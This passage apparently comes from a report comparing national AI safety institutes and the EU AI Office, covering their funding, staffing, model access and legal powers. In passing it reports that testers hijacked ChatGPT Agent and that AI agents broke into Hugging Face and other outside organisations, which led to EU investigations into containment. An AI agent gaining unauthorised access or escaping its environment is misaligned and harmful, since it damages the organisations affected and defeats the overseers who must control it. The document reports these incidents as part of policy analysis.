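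Evaluations of foreign models have become a large part of the institute's public output. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it later assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the institute needed no permission to test them. The institute also signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, to help evaluate AI before the government buys it.

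The institute also continued to test American models. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the institute had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. By combining them with a way of hijacking the agent, the testers could take control about half the time. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem within one business day. This result is more useful than most of the published scores, and it counts against the claim that the institute had given up on safety.

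### "Super Intelligence" and the White House

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", and federal agencies began to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", his preferred term. NASA, for instance, added a notice about the order to an old explainer, now called *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024). In October the institute was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and "SI" replaced "AI" on its web page. Its tasks barely changed, so this renaming is much weaker evidence of the institute's purpose than the one in 2025.

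The change in who controls the institute matters more. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report by The Information, said that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the institute. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made.

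By early November the arrangement looked looser than that plan. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the institute's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. The institute was still part of the Commerce Department.

Critics of the change fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think being closer to Trump could bring the institute more attention and perhaps more money. The same argument applies to Britain's reorganisation in July, but there the whole institute moved. Losing three officials could weaken the American institute, which is small and already lacks a permanent director, even if those officials gain influence.

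The concern about buried findings has some basis. According to ABC News, members of Congress began asking in August 2026 why the institute had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The institute still tells people how to test models, but it publishes less about what its own tests have found. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a new test of chemistry risks, which the company Scale AI published in October. In November the institute asked for comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" here means the extra help that a model gives someone attempting a task, such as making a weapon.

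The government has been even more secretive about the rules for testing. In August, weeks after AI agents had broken into several companies, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The institute has a role in the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found in September that the administration had not released the text. The administration later refused to give key documents to the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for them under freedom of information law and thought it had a deal, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Cairncross's office sent the refusal letter.

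### The September 2026 access dispute

That office also caused the most serious dispute so far between the two countries over testing. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report the next day.

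By then Anthropic had withheld one model, Mythos 5.1. It said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the government to extend access to more partners, at home and abroad. On 22 September, the day Trump and Burnham met at the United Nations, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to the British testers. OpenAI declined to comment, so its response to the request is less clear.

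The administration gave two reasons for the request. First, it wanted to make sure that American systems were safe before companies shared the models with partners. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) places the request amid growing concern in the White House about what these models could do in a cyber-attack. Second, it made the request "because they're American companies", a senior official told Politico, adding that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

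The security argument is partly reasonable. A model that can find unknown software flaws helps defenders most if they get it first, and a short American head start would give them time to repair their systems. It is less clear why British testers were a danger in the meantime. They work for the government of a close intelligence ally, and they had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the spring without public objection from Washington. If there was already a rule that the United States goes first, it had not caused similar trouble before.

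The request fit a wider pattern. In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials had begun to decide which companies and other organizations could use the newest models, a choice developers had previously made. Earlier in the year, according to Bloomberg, the government had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A company with that experience is likely to treat a White House request almost as an order.

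On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. It said the UK institute had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan lobbied privately (cited in Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). The White House gave no public reason. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, treats the reversal as part of a softer line on AI safety: two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

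Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days matches the time between the two newspaper reports. The restriction probably lasted longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before Politico's story appeared. The practical damage also varied by model. British testers can use a publicly released model like any other customer, though they lose the chance to report a flaw before release. They could not use Mythos 5.1 this way because it was not on general sale.

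In practice, voluntary access to models requires consent from both the company and its government. The UK institute had spent three years earning the companies' consent, but its skills and its agreements with them did not help once the US government objected. The 2024 memorandum did not help either, because it had never promised access to models. The UK succeeded because its minister had good contacts and its ally was willing to listen.

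This should worry other countries more than it worries Britain. An institute in a smaller country has less to offer developers and less influence in Washington, and an interruption to its access might go unreported. It can still test open-weight models, as the Americans do with Chinese ones, but these are usually some months behind the frontier. To test the newest American models, it would have to wait for a review under rules that the White House has not published. The US institute, which has $10 million a year and no permanent director, would do part of the technical work.

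## Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada: institutes built on existing research bodies

Four more governments opened institutes in 2024. Like the United States, they relied on organisations they already had. Only Canada followed Britain in putting its institute inside a ministry, though a research charity runs one of the institute's two research streams.

| Country | Opened | Host body | Announced money |
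|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) | ¥380 million from the 2024–25 supplementary budget, then ¥8.8 billion from the next one |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million over five years, for the whole centre |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) | 10 to 20 billion won a year, a tentative figure from 2024 |
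| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the industry ministry | C$50 million over five years |

### Japan: guides first, testing later

Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, announced an institute in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit. It opened on 14 February 2024 inside IPA, an agency of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024) lists three provisional tasks: researching standards for safety evaluation, studying evaluation methods, and working with similar institutes abroad, such as those in Britain and the United States. The director, Akiko Murakami, came from the insurance group Sompo and was still its chief data officer in April 2026.

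Many parts of the Japanese government have a say in the institute. Ten ministries and agencies founded it with five public research and technology bodies, and the number of ministries has since grown to 12, according to a chart by the institute, which calls itself J-AISI (2025). A council led by the Cabinet Office reviews policy, and a steering committee under the director considers individual projects. The secretariat at IPA does the work in six small teams. The research bodies include RIKEN, Japan's best-known science institute, and the National Institute of Informatics. They have their own laboratories and budgets and cooperate with the institute under partnership agreements.

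Guidance is the easiest thing for an institute with this structure and few researchers to produce, and Japan's published its two main guides in September 2024. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) describes how the institute based both on a term-by-term comparison of Japan's AI guidelines for business with NIST's risk framework. Officials had begun the comparison in January 2024, before the institute opened.

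The first guide lists what companies that build or supply AI systems should check, including harmful output, misinformation, fairness, privacy, security and data quality. The second covers red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. It explains how to plan the exercise, carry out the attacks and report what needs fixing. The institute revised both guides in March 2025. The first gained material on multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, and the second gained detailed procedures from a trial on a prototype system.

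These guides define safety more broadly than the British institute does. Japan's definition includes fairness, privacy and transparency, and covers physical, psychological and economic risks. The guides are also meant for ordinary businesses. A hospital buying a chatbot could use them, but would have little use for a test of whether a frontier model can plan a cyber-attack.

Companies using a checklist still have to write their own test questions, so in September 2025 the institute released free, open-source evaluation software with ready-made data sets. About ten companies joined a task force to suggest improvements. J-AISI's annual report, *AIセーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), also lists a guide to handling AI incidents, a handbook for companies' chief AI officers, and working groups on robotics and healthcare. In October 2025 the institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic on sharing evaluation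 methods and developing tools, but the main terms do not include access to models before release.

Japan's own government has been the institute's harshest critic. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) wrote in its April 2026 plan for strengthening the institute, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, that the institute lacked the people and equipment to build evaluation tools or evaluate models itself. The institute had given other countries a data set made by the National Institute of Informatics, and had published under its own name a testing tool built by NEC and other contractors. It did not check models for backdoors or deliberate manipulation. The Cabinet Office blamed a shortage of staff and money, and concluded that the institute had ended up producing only guides for companies. The criticism is persuasive because the Cabinet Office leads the council that supervises the institute, though it was also arguing for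 more money.

The institute was short of staff and money. It had 31 staff, including some who also held jobs at IPA or RIKEN, and ¥380 million (about $2.5 million at the Cabinet Office's exchange rate) from the 2024–25 supplementary budget. The next supplementary budget gave it ¥8.8 billion, 23 times as much, but these budgets are one-off and don't guarantee similar funding every year.

The new money came with a goal of matching the UK institute. On 19 December 2025 a committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party urged the government to use the UK institute as a benchmark, double the Japanese institute's staff to 60 and offer salaries above civil service rates. It also wanted developers to submit frontier models to the Japanese institute for evaluation before release. The same day Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi ordered ministers to aim for 200 people, "on a par with Britain". The Cabinet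 Office plans for fewer, with 60 people in the 2026 financial year and 100 by 2028.

It also asked ministries to lend the institute 13 officials for a year or two. Five would work on guidelines, data quality and certification for fields such as healthcare and finance, and three on AI security and defence. Officials on loan will help run a larger organisation, but few will be able to test a frontier model, so the institute has to hire people who can.

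The planned tests would cover the British concern that a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, as well as Japanese concerns about deepfakes and copyright infringement. In *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), the economy ministry (経済産業省) set out a smaller first batch of work, including one guide to AI agents, one tool for assessing their risks, three data sets and a proposed scheme for certifying AI systems as safe, which would take the institute well beyond the British model.

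Japan has borrowed from Britain twice, and the evidence is stronger for the second time. In a presentation, J-AISI (2025) traced its founding to the Bletchley summit and the Hiroshima AI Process, through which Japan led the G7 countries to agree on principles for AI developers in 2023. Britain clearly influenced the institute's name and timing, but its tasks and host body had more in common with the American institute, so the original design was a hybrid. In 2025, the prime minister and the ruling party both named the UK institute as the standard to meet.

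Even so, Japan's Cabinet Office plans to combine the best of several foreign models rather than copy one. It sorts foreign institutes into three types: Britain and the United States, which do their own testing; the EU and France, which work through law; and Singapore, Canada and South Korea, which rely on open-source tools and researchers. If Japan can carry out this plan, the result would be a synthesis on Rose's scale.

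Japan's AI Act of 2025 imposes no penalties on companies, and some refused to cooperate when the government investigated AI under it. On 18 November 2026, a Cabinet Office working group released an outline for revising the act, which the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (日本時事新聞) described in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). Providers of high-performance AI would have to take safety measures and report serious harm, and the government could punish them for ignoring its orders. The revised act would also cover foreign providers if enough people in Japan used their services.

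The same outline would write a larger role for the institute into law, but does not specify what that role would be, which models the rules would cover, or how heavy the penalties would be. The institute already expects to give technical help with investigations under the present act, so it may well become a regulator's expert adviser, and its access to models could then depend less on goodwill.

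The partners of Japan's AI safety institute are also building their own tests. In October 2026 the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology and two companies, Preferred Networks and Sakura Internet, announced a platform that will keep checking AI models with automatically generated borderline questions. They hope to have it running in the next financial year, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026). The platform may prove useful to the safety institute, which plans to try out its partners' testing technology. But much of Japan's testing expertise is still outside the safety institute, and the Cabinet Office had complained that the institute could not direct the national laboratories.

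### Singapore: a new title for a university centre

Singapore turned an existing research centre into its AI safety institute. In June 2022 its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both regulates and promotes the digital industry, chose Nanyang Technological University to set up the Digital Trust Centre. The centre's original subjects were secure data sharing, digital identity and algorithms for judging whether a system is trustworthy, according to the Economic Development Board's *NTU to set up 50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*. The centre, already led by Lam Kwok Yan, a computer scientist at the university, became the AI safety institute on 22 May 2024, the day after leaders in Seoul backed a network of institutes.

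The institute's budget must be smaller than the usual figure of S$10 million a year. IMDA and the National Research Foundation promised S$50 million over five years for digital trust, The Edge Singapore reported, which averages S$10 million a year, but the money also pays for the Digital Trust Centre's other research and for training. According to the centre's *About Us* page, the grant began on 1 October 2022, some 20 months before the institute existed. If it does last five years, it will run out in the autumn of 2027.

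The institute has four initial areas of work: testing and evaluation, the safe design and use of models, "content assurance" (how people can tell whether AI made or altered content), and governance. IMDA, a close partner, has its own testing framework and toolkit, AI Verify, so Singapore had local software to build on and did not depend on Inspect.

Its most distinctive work is on languages and cultures. Developers do much of their safety testing in English, but a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. Translating the test questions solves only part of this problem, because somebody has to know the culture to think of some questions in the first place. A stereotype about an ethnic group or a region may be obvious to a reader in Malaysia or Japan and mean nothing to a tester in London.

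In November 2024 Singapore held a red-teaming challenge to look for such failures in large language models. Japan sent people from the National Institute of Informatics, the universities of Tokyo and Kyoto, and the Japan Deep Learning Association. The challenge returned in January 2026, and J-AISI brought private security companies. Japan and Singapore also led the discussion of multilingual evaluation at the Network's first meeting, and the Network later ran a joint exercise to test it. This work contributed to the science of testing, and the British institute was not well placed to do it alone.

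Singapore copied the name and the focus on evaluation but little else. The centre's staff, money, host and home-grown software all came from earlier Singaporean decisions. IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* mentions government talks with the earlier British and American institutes about joint research, shared methods and training, but talks about working together are not evidence that either institute shaped the centre. The timing suggests that Singapore wanted a recognised member of the new network and gave the role to the most suitable organisation it had. The multilingual testing since then shows that the centre does substantive work in that role.

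### South Korea: a basis in law, and six testers

South Korea hosted the Seoul summit with Britain in May 2024 and announced there that it would create an institute. The institute opened that November in Seongnam, a technology hub south of the capital, as part of ETRI, a large state-funded research institute. The first director was Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University. The government planned for at least 30 staff.

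Two years later the institute still had far fewer testers than it needed. On 28 September 2026 the business newspaper Edaily (이데일리), in *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’*, reported that only six people there did technical evaluations, and that its budget and computing power were well below those of Britain, the United States and Japan. The headline's comparison with 200 in Britain is a little unfair, because 200 is roughly the UK institute's entire staff, of whom just over 100 are technical. The gap is still very large, and South Korea has a bigger AI industry than most countries in the Network.

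The shortage matters more because of the AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2024 and which took effect in January 2026. The act authorises the science minister to run an AI safety institute and sets out its tasks, which include analysing risks, researching evaluation methods and cooperating with other countries. Neither the British nor the American institute has a comparable basis in law. A Korean minister could still underfund the institute, but could not redefine its purpose just by announcing a change.

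The act also sets duties for companies whose AI systems took more than a set amount of computing power to train. They must identify, assess and reduce the risks, and report the results to the science ministry. The ministry enforces these duties, so the institute is not a regulator. But the ministry needs technical advice on whether a company's risk assessment is sound, and the institute is the obvious choice to give it. Six evaluators could perhaps review a few such reports properly, but they could hardly repeat the tests behind them, especially with little computing power.

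The act also doesn't put enough pressure on companies to make up for the lack of testers. Fines are at most 30 million won, around $20,000, and the government promised at least a year's grace before imposing any. Companies must report on their own safety work, but they don't have to give outside testers a model before release, so the institute still has to ask for that access.

The evidence that South Korea copied Britain is mixed. It adopted the British name and announced its institute at a summit it was running jointly with Britain, so it certainly knew the model well. But it made its own choices about the institute's host organisation and legal basis. Simmons and colleagues treat a policy that governments adopt formally but do little to carry out as a sign of emulation. The institute's staffing fits that description well. The legislation fits it less well, because a government interested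 only in appearances would not have needed to write the institute into an act.

### Canada: two streams of research

In April 2024, Canada promised C$50 million over five years for an institute, as part of a larger package of AI spending, and it opened the institute that November. The institute belongs to the industry ministry, much like the British one did before July 2026, but most of the research takes place elsewhere, in two streams.

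CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, runs the first stream. It is a charity that has managed Canada's national AI research strategy since 2017 and has close links with the main AI centres in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton. Researchers propose projects on AI safety and CIFAR funds the best. Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, and Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, became the stream's first co-directors. In the second stream, the National Research Council, the federal government's research agency, carries out projects that the government chooses, in areas such as cybersecurity.

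This is a sensible division. University researchers can follow a problem for years, publish what they find and criticise a company or a minister without much fear for their jobs. They are less suited to confidential tests that must be finished in the fortnight before a model's release, or to work involving secret intelligence. A government laboratory can do both, at least in principle. The risk is that the institute becomes mainly a funder, without a large team of its own that improves by testing one model after another.

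Some of the strongest evidence of British contact before an institute opened comes from Canada. The two countries agreed a partnership on the science of AI safety in May 2024, six months before the Canadian institute opened, when its design could still have changed. The institute's name and its place in a ministry match the British model. Its grants probably have a Canadian origin, since CIFAR had been funding AI research for years before Britain had a taskforce. But the UK institute announced its first grants programme in May 2024, so the British example may also have influenced them. The two governments later combined their efforts in the Alignment Project, which both institutes announced in July 2025.

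### What a host provides and what it costs

The clearest benefit of building an institute on an existing research body is speed. Japan's institute opened two months after Kishida announced it, and Singapore's needed only a decision. A new organisation would have had to find offices, set up a payroll and recruit staff before starting work. Speed mattered a lot when governments were announcing institutes at summits every few months.

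A host also provides staff who know the field, and it can sign contracts. IPA could pay companies to build software for the Japanese institute, J-AISI, long before the institute could have built it itself. But borrowed staff still work for other employers. In its annual report, J-AISI describes itself as a virtual organisation whose members work under different rules for handling information, and it admits that its many layers of management make it hard to respond quickly. This is a serious drawback because developers may give testers only a few days with a new model.

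A university or state agency has a secure legal existence, and its projects may well survive a change of minister, but it has no resulting right to see anyone's model. South Korea's institute has the firmest legal footing of the four but, by Edaily's count, very few staff.

Pay is probably the biggest constraint. The Japanese institute says that limits on public servants' pay make it harder to recruit AI specialists, who are scarce everywhere. Britain got round a similar problem with its technical allowance, and Japan's ruling party wants something like it. Universities in some countries have more freedom over salaries, but they also lose researchers to AI companies. Canada's grants partly avoid the problem because researchers can stay in their university posts.

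The effect on independence varies. All four institutes depend on a ministry or agency that also wants the country's AI industry to grow, though nobody has shown that any of them softened a finding for that reason. The influence is easier to see in their aims. The Digital Trust Centre exists partly to help industry go digital. In *JAI-Trust*, a May 2026 presentation, Murakami (村上, 2026) described the Japanese institute's purpose as making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The institute's three roles were, in order, encouraging good products, helping Japanese industry through international standards, and preventing threats to national security.

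An institute with such aims will spend less time on frontier models, which may be reasonable. Britain and the United States already test those models, and a third team repeating the work with a tenth of the computing power would add little. The British institute is also unlikely to write a safety guide for Japanese care robots. But the choice makes sense only while the larger institutes share their findings. If they stop, a country that specialised in guidance would have few people able to check a new model.

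Small institutes can reduce that risk by working together. In October 2026 the Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop, where the Koreans presented their work on red-teaming multimodal models. Akinai (春夏冬, 2026) reports in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* that 30 people attended over two days, about as many as the Japanese institute employed in March.

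## The European Union, France, India, Kenya and China: bodies that depart from the British design

The European Union's AI Office can demand access to developers' models and fine a company that refuses, whereas the British, American and Japanese institutes have to ask for access. France and India kept the voluntary approach but spread the work across laboratories they already had. China's nearest equivalent is an association of research bodies, and Kenya joined the Network without having an institute.

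### The EU AI Office: a tester with a law behind it

The European Commission, the EU's executive, opened the AI Office in 2024 inside its digital policy department. Britain had little influence on the office's legal powers, which come from the AI Act. The Commission proposed the act in April 2021, two years before the British taskforce existed, and EU legislators added the rules on general-purpose models while negotiating the text.

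Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber-attacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. British evaluations cover most of these risks, but not threats to fundamental rights. The office therefore deals with questions such as discrimination, which Britain dropped in 2025.

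These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. During the first year, most of the leading developers followed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet the duties. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while Meta refused to sign.

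The European Commission would rather not start with its formal powers, which come in steps. Its official answer on enforcement, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the Commission's first tool of choice. In these talks, officials and a company's engineers go over the company's safety work.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
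|---|---|---|
| Information request | Demand documents and explanations | None beyond stating the legal basis and purpose |
| Evaluation | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so | The information is insufficient, or the model may pose a systemic risk |
| Measures | Tell the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
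| Fine | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

The European Commission's *Article 92*, the act's text on evaluations, requires the office to consult a board of member states before it tests a model. A panel of outside scientists can also prompt a test by sending the office a formal alert. *Article 93* words its measures as requests, but *Article 101* allows a fine for ignoring one. A provider can avoid a dispute by offering commitments on how it will reduce a risk, which the Commission can then make binding under *Article 93*.

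The 3% limit exceeds €15 million once a company's turnover passes €500 million, so it is the limit that applies to the large developers. South Korea's maximum fine, by comparison, is around $20,000.

### What the office can ask to see

Testers' access to a model can vary greatly. With ordinary access, they type questions and read the answers, as a customer would. Testers who have the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model independently, examine its internal workings and retrain it to check for hidden abilities.

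The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, allows the Commission to ask for either kind. Access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, but it can include source code, weights, the computers that host the model, and everything the company's own employees can use. The Commission can set minimum speeds so that a company cannot provide a connection too slow for testing. It can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the testers did. This is useful because a developer that knows the test questions could train its next model to pass them.

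The same rules guard against testers who are too close to the industry. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider any contract between the expert and an AI provider over at least the previous 12 months, and any owners, managers or staff they share. The company can object to the choice. These safeguards can rule out qualified experts, since many of the people who know how to test frontier models have recently worked for a frontier developer.

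In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings if the model appears at first sight to break the law and there is a risk of serious damage, for instance to health or safety. The EU can therefore obtain models, require incident reports and halt a release, three powers that British MPs found missing in the UK.

### First use, in August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, found the earlier supervision "very cooperative". The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs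 pratiques de sécurité* reported two days later.

The Commission sent the safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how they stopped people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave to outside evaluators, what they did with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitored a model after release. Virkkunen said some providers did not receive the questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. This gives companies a good reason to cooperate early, and it is some evidence that a body with legal powers can also have a working relationship with developers.

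The questions had become urgent that summer, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euractiv had earlier reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the first incident under the AI Act. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

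*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's account of the Euronews report, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen confirmed the subjects of the requests without naming the companies. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

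The investigation may fail on a point of law. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both incidents. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but legislators wrote that limit with planned trials in mind, such as testing a new system in a hospital, and an agent that gets out of a laboratory by accident does not fit it neatly.

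The Commission has a reasonable answer. Providers must tell it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the act clearly has some bearing on models before their release. A duty to reduce the risk of losing control would also mean little if it began only at release. Still, it is hard to read an exemption for testing as excluding tests that go wrong. If the lawyers are right, the EU will have strong powers over models on sale but weak ones over models that companies are still testing in-house, where Britain's voluntary system is also weakest.

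By early December the Commission had publicly used only the lowest of its formal powers and had announced no compulsory evaluations or fines. It will face a harder test when it asks an American company for the weights of a new model. In September the White House objected to American companies voluntarily giving new models to British testers.

### More powers, and 71 people

The European Union amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, Parliament passed it on 16 June 2026, and the AI Office's new powers applied from 2 August, as Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records.

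The amendment gave companies more time to comply with the rules on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. The deadline is now December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The amendment also made the AI Office the only supervisor of most AI systems whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the maker of the underlying model. For example, the office now supervises an assistant built by a model developer's sister company, which a national authority might have supervised before. The office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, and it can carry out on-site inspections of the systems it supervises.

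The office has a small staff for this much work. Its two most relevant units, one for regulation and compliance and one for the risks of the most advanced models, together employed 71 people in mid-2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). The Commission expected about 40 more posts in 2027. The UK institute already had more than 100 technical staff, with no law to enforce and no online platforms to supervise. Under the amendment, the Commission should give the office adequate staff and money, but only "without prejudice" to the EU's budget process, so neither is guaranteed.

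Outside experts fill part of the gap. In June the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent specialists for two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, became the office's lead scientific adviser and supports its work on testing.

Legal powers do not replace this expertise. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) points out that not knowing what to ask for hurts an institute more if it lacks the power to compel companies. But even a regulator that can demand any document has to know which documents matter.

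The EU's AI Office does some of the same testing as the UK institute, but it does so to enforce a law. Britain may have influenced the methods of the office's safety unit, but the office was not modelled on the UK institute.

### France: four bodies and no new one

France announced the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA, from its French name) on 31 January 2025, days before it hosted the AI summit in Paris. The institute was meant to bring together public bodies that already worked on the subject (Campus France, *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs*, 2025). The government did not create a new legal entity for it.

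The French institute has four members (LNE, 2025): ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; Inria, the state research institute for computer science; PEReN, a team of data scientists who help French regulators examine digital platforms; and LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory. By 2025, LNE had evaluated AI for more than 15 years and had carried out over 1,500 evaluations of systems that process language or images or control robots.

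LNE, a French public laboratory, was testing AI long before the Bletchley summit. Britain added the focus on frontier models and early access to them. Most of LNE's experience is with narrower systems, where a tester can say in advance what a correct result looks like. That experience is useful, but a good method for scoring a translation program does not show how to test whether a model could plan a cyber-attack.

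INESIA's programme is to study systemic risks to national security, help put AI regulation into effect, and evaluate the performance and reliability of models. Among its members, ANSSI is strongest on security, PEReN on regulation and LNE on performance. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, leads the institute with the economy ministry's directorate for business. According to InDiplomacy, Clara Chappaz, then the minister for AI, said the institute would help to "build trust" so that everyone could use AI with confidence.

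France put "security" in its institute's name two weeks before Britain did, and placed the institute under a security body 18 months before the British one moved to the prime minister's office. This timing makes it harder to treat every later use of the word as an imitation of Britain or a gesture to the United States, though it does not prove that Britain borrowed from France.

A few months later the French government's *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025) called INESIA a first in Europe, but the UK institute had opened 15 months earlier and the AI Office was already running. The claim could be true only in the sense that no other EU country had a national institute of this type.

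INESIA's legal role is to advise others, and it can't compel a developer to do anything. If a French test found a serious fault in a frontier model, any enforcement would have to come from the European Commission's AI Office in Brussels, because the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

INESIA is France's adaptation of the British model. Shortly before hosting the summit that followed Bletchley and Seoul, France took up the idea of a recognisable national body for evaluating advanced AI, but built it by grouping French institutions under a coordinating secretariat. The arrangement was cheap and quick to set up, and each member kept its own staff and priorities. Japan's institute has a similar structure, and the Japanese government later complained that nobody could direct the partner laboratories.

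### India: from regulation to standards

India announced its institute on 30 January 2025, one day before France. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, presented it as part of the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme that also pays for computing power, data sets and start-ups.

The ministry had first considered something closer to a regulator. On 7 October 2024 it consulted companies including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, the software industry body NASSCOM, several of the Indian Institutes of Technology, and campaign groups such as Access Now. It then planned an institute that would set standards, identify risks and detect harm, but would not regulate. Most of the participants named were companies or their associations, which had an obvious interest in that result. But the government also had its own reasons not to regulate, since it wanted faster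 adoption of AI and an Indian regulator would have had little power over models trained in California.

India's institute uses a hub-and-spoke model. A small central team in the IndiaAI Mission chooses subjects and coordinates the work, while universities, research institutes and companies carry out the projects. Unlike Canada's institute, which can also call on a national laboratory, India's depends on its partners for nearly everything.

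For the Indian institute's first budget, the ministry could draw on ₹20 crore (200 million rupees, or about $2.3 million) set aside for the mission's "Safe and Trusted AI" work. That was roughly 0.2% of the mission's total budget of ₹10,372 crore, and less than the UK institute spends in two weeks. More could come from other parts of the mission, and Indian salaries are lower, but that sum could not fund a programme of frontier evaluations.

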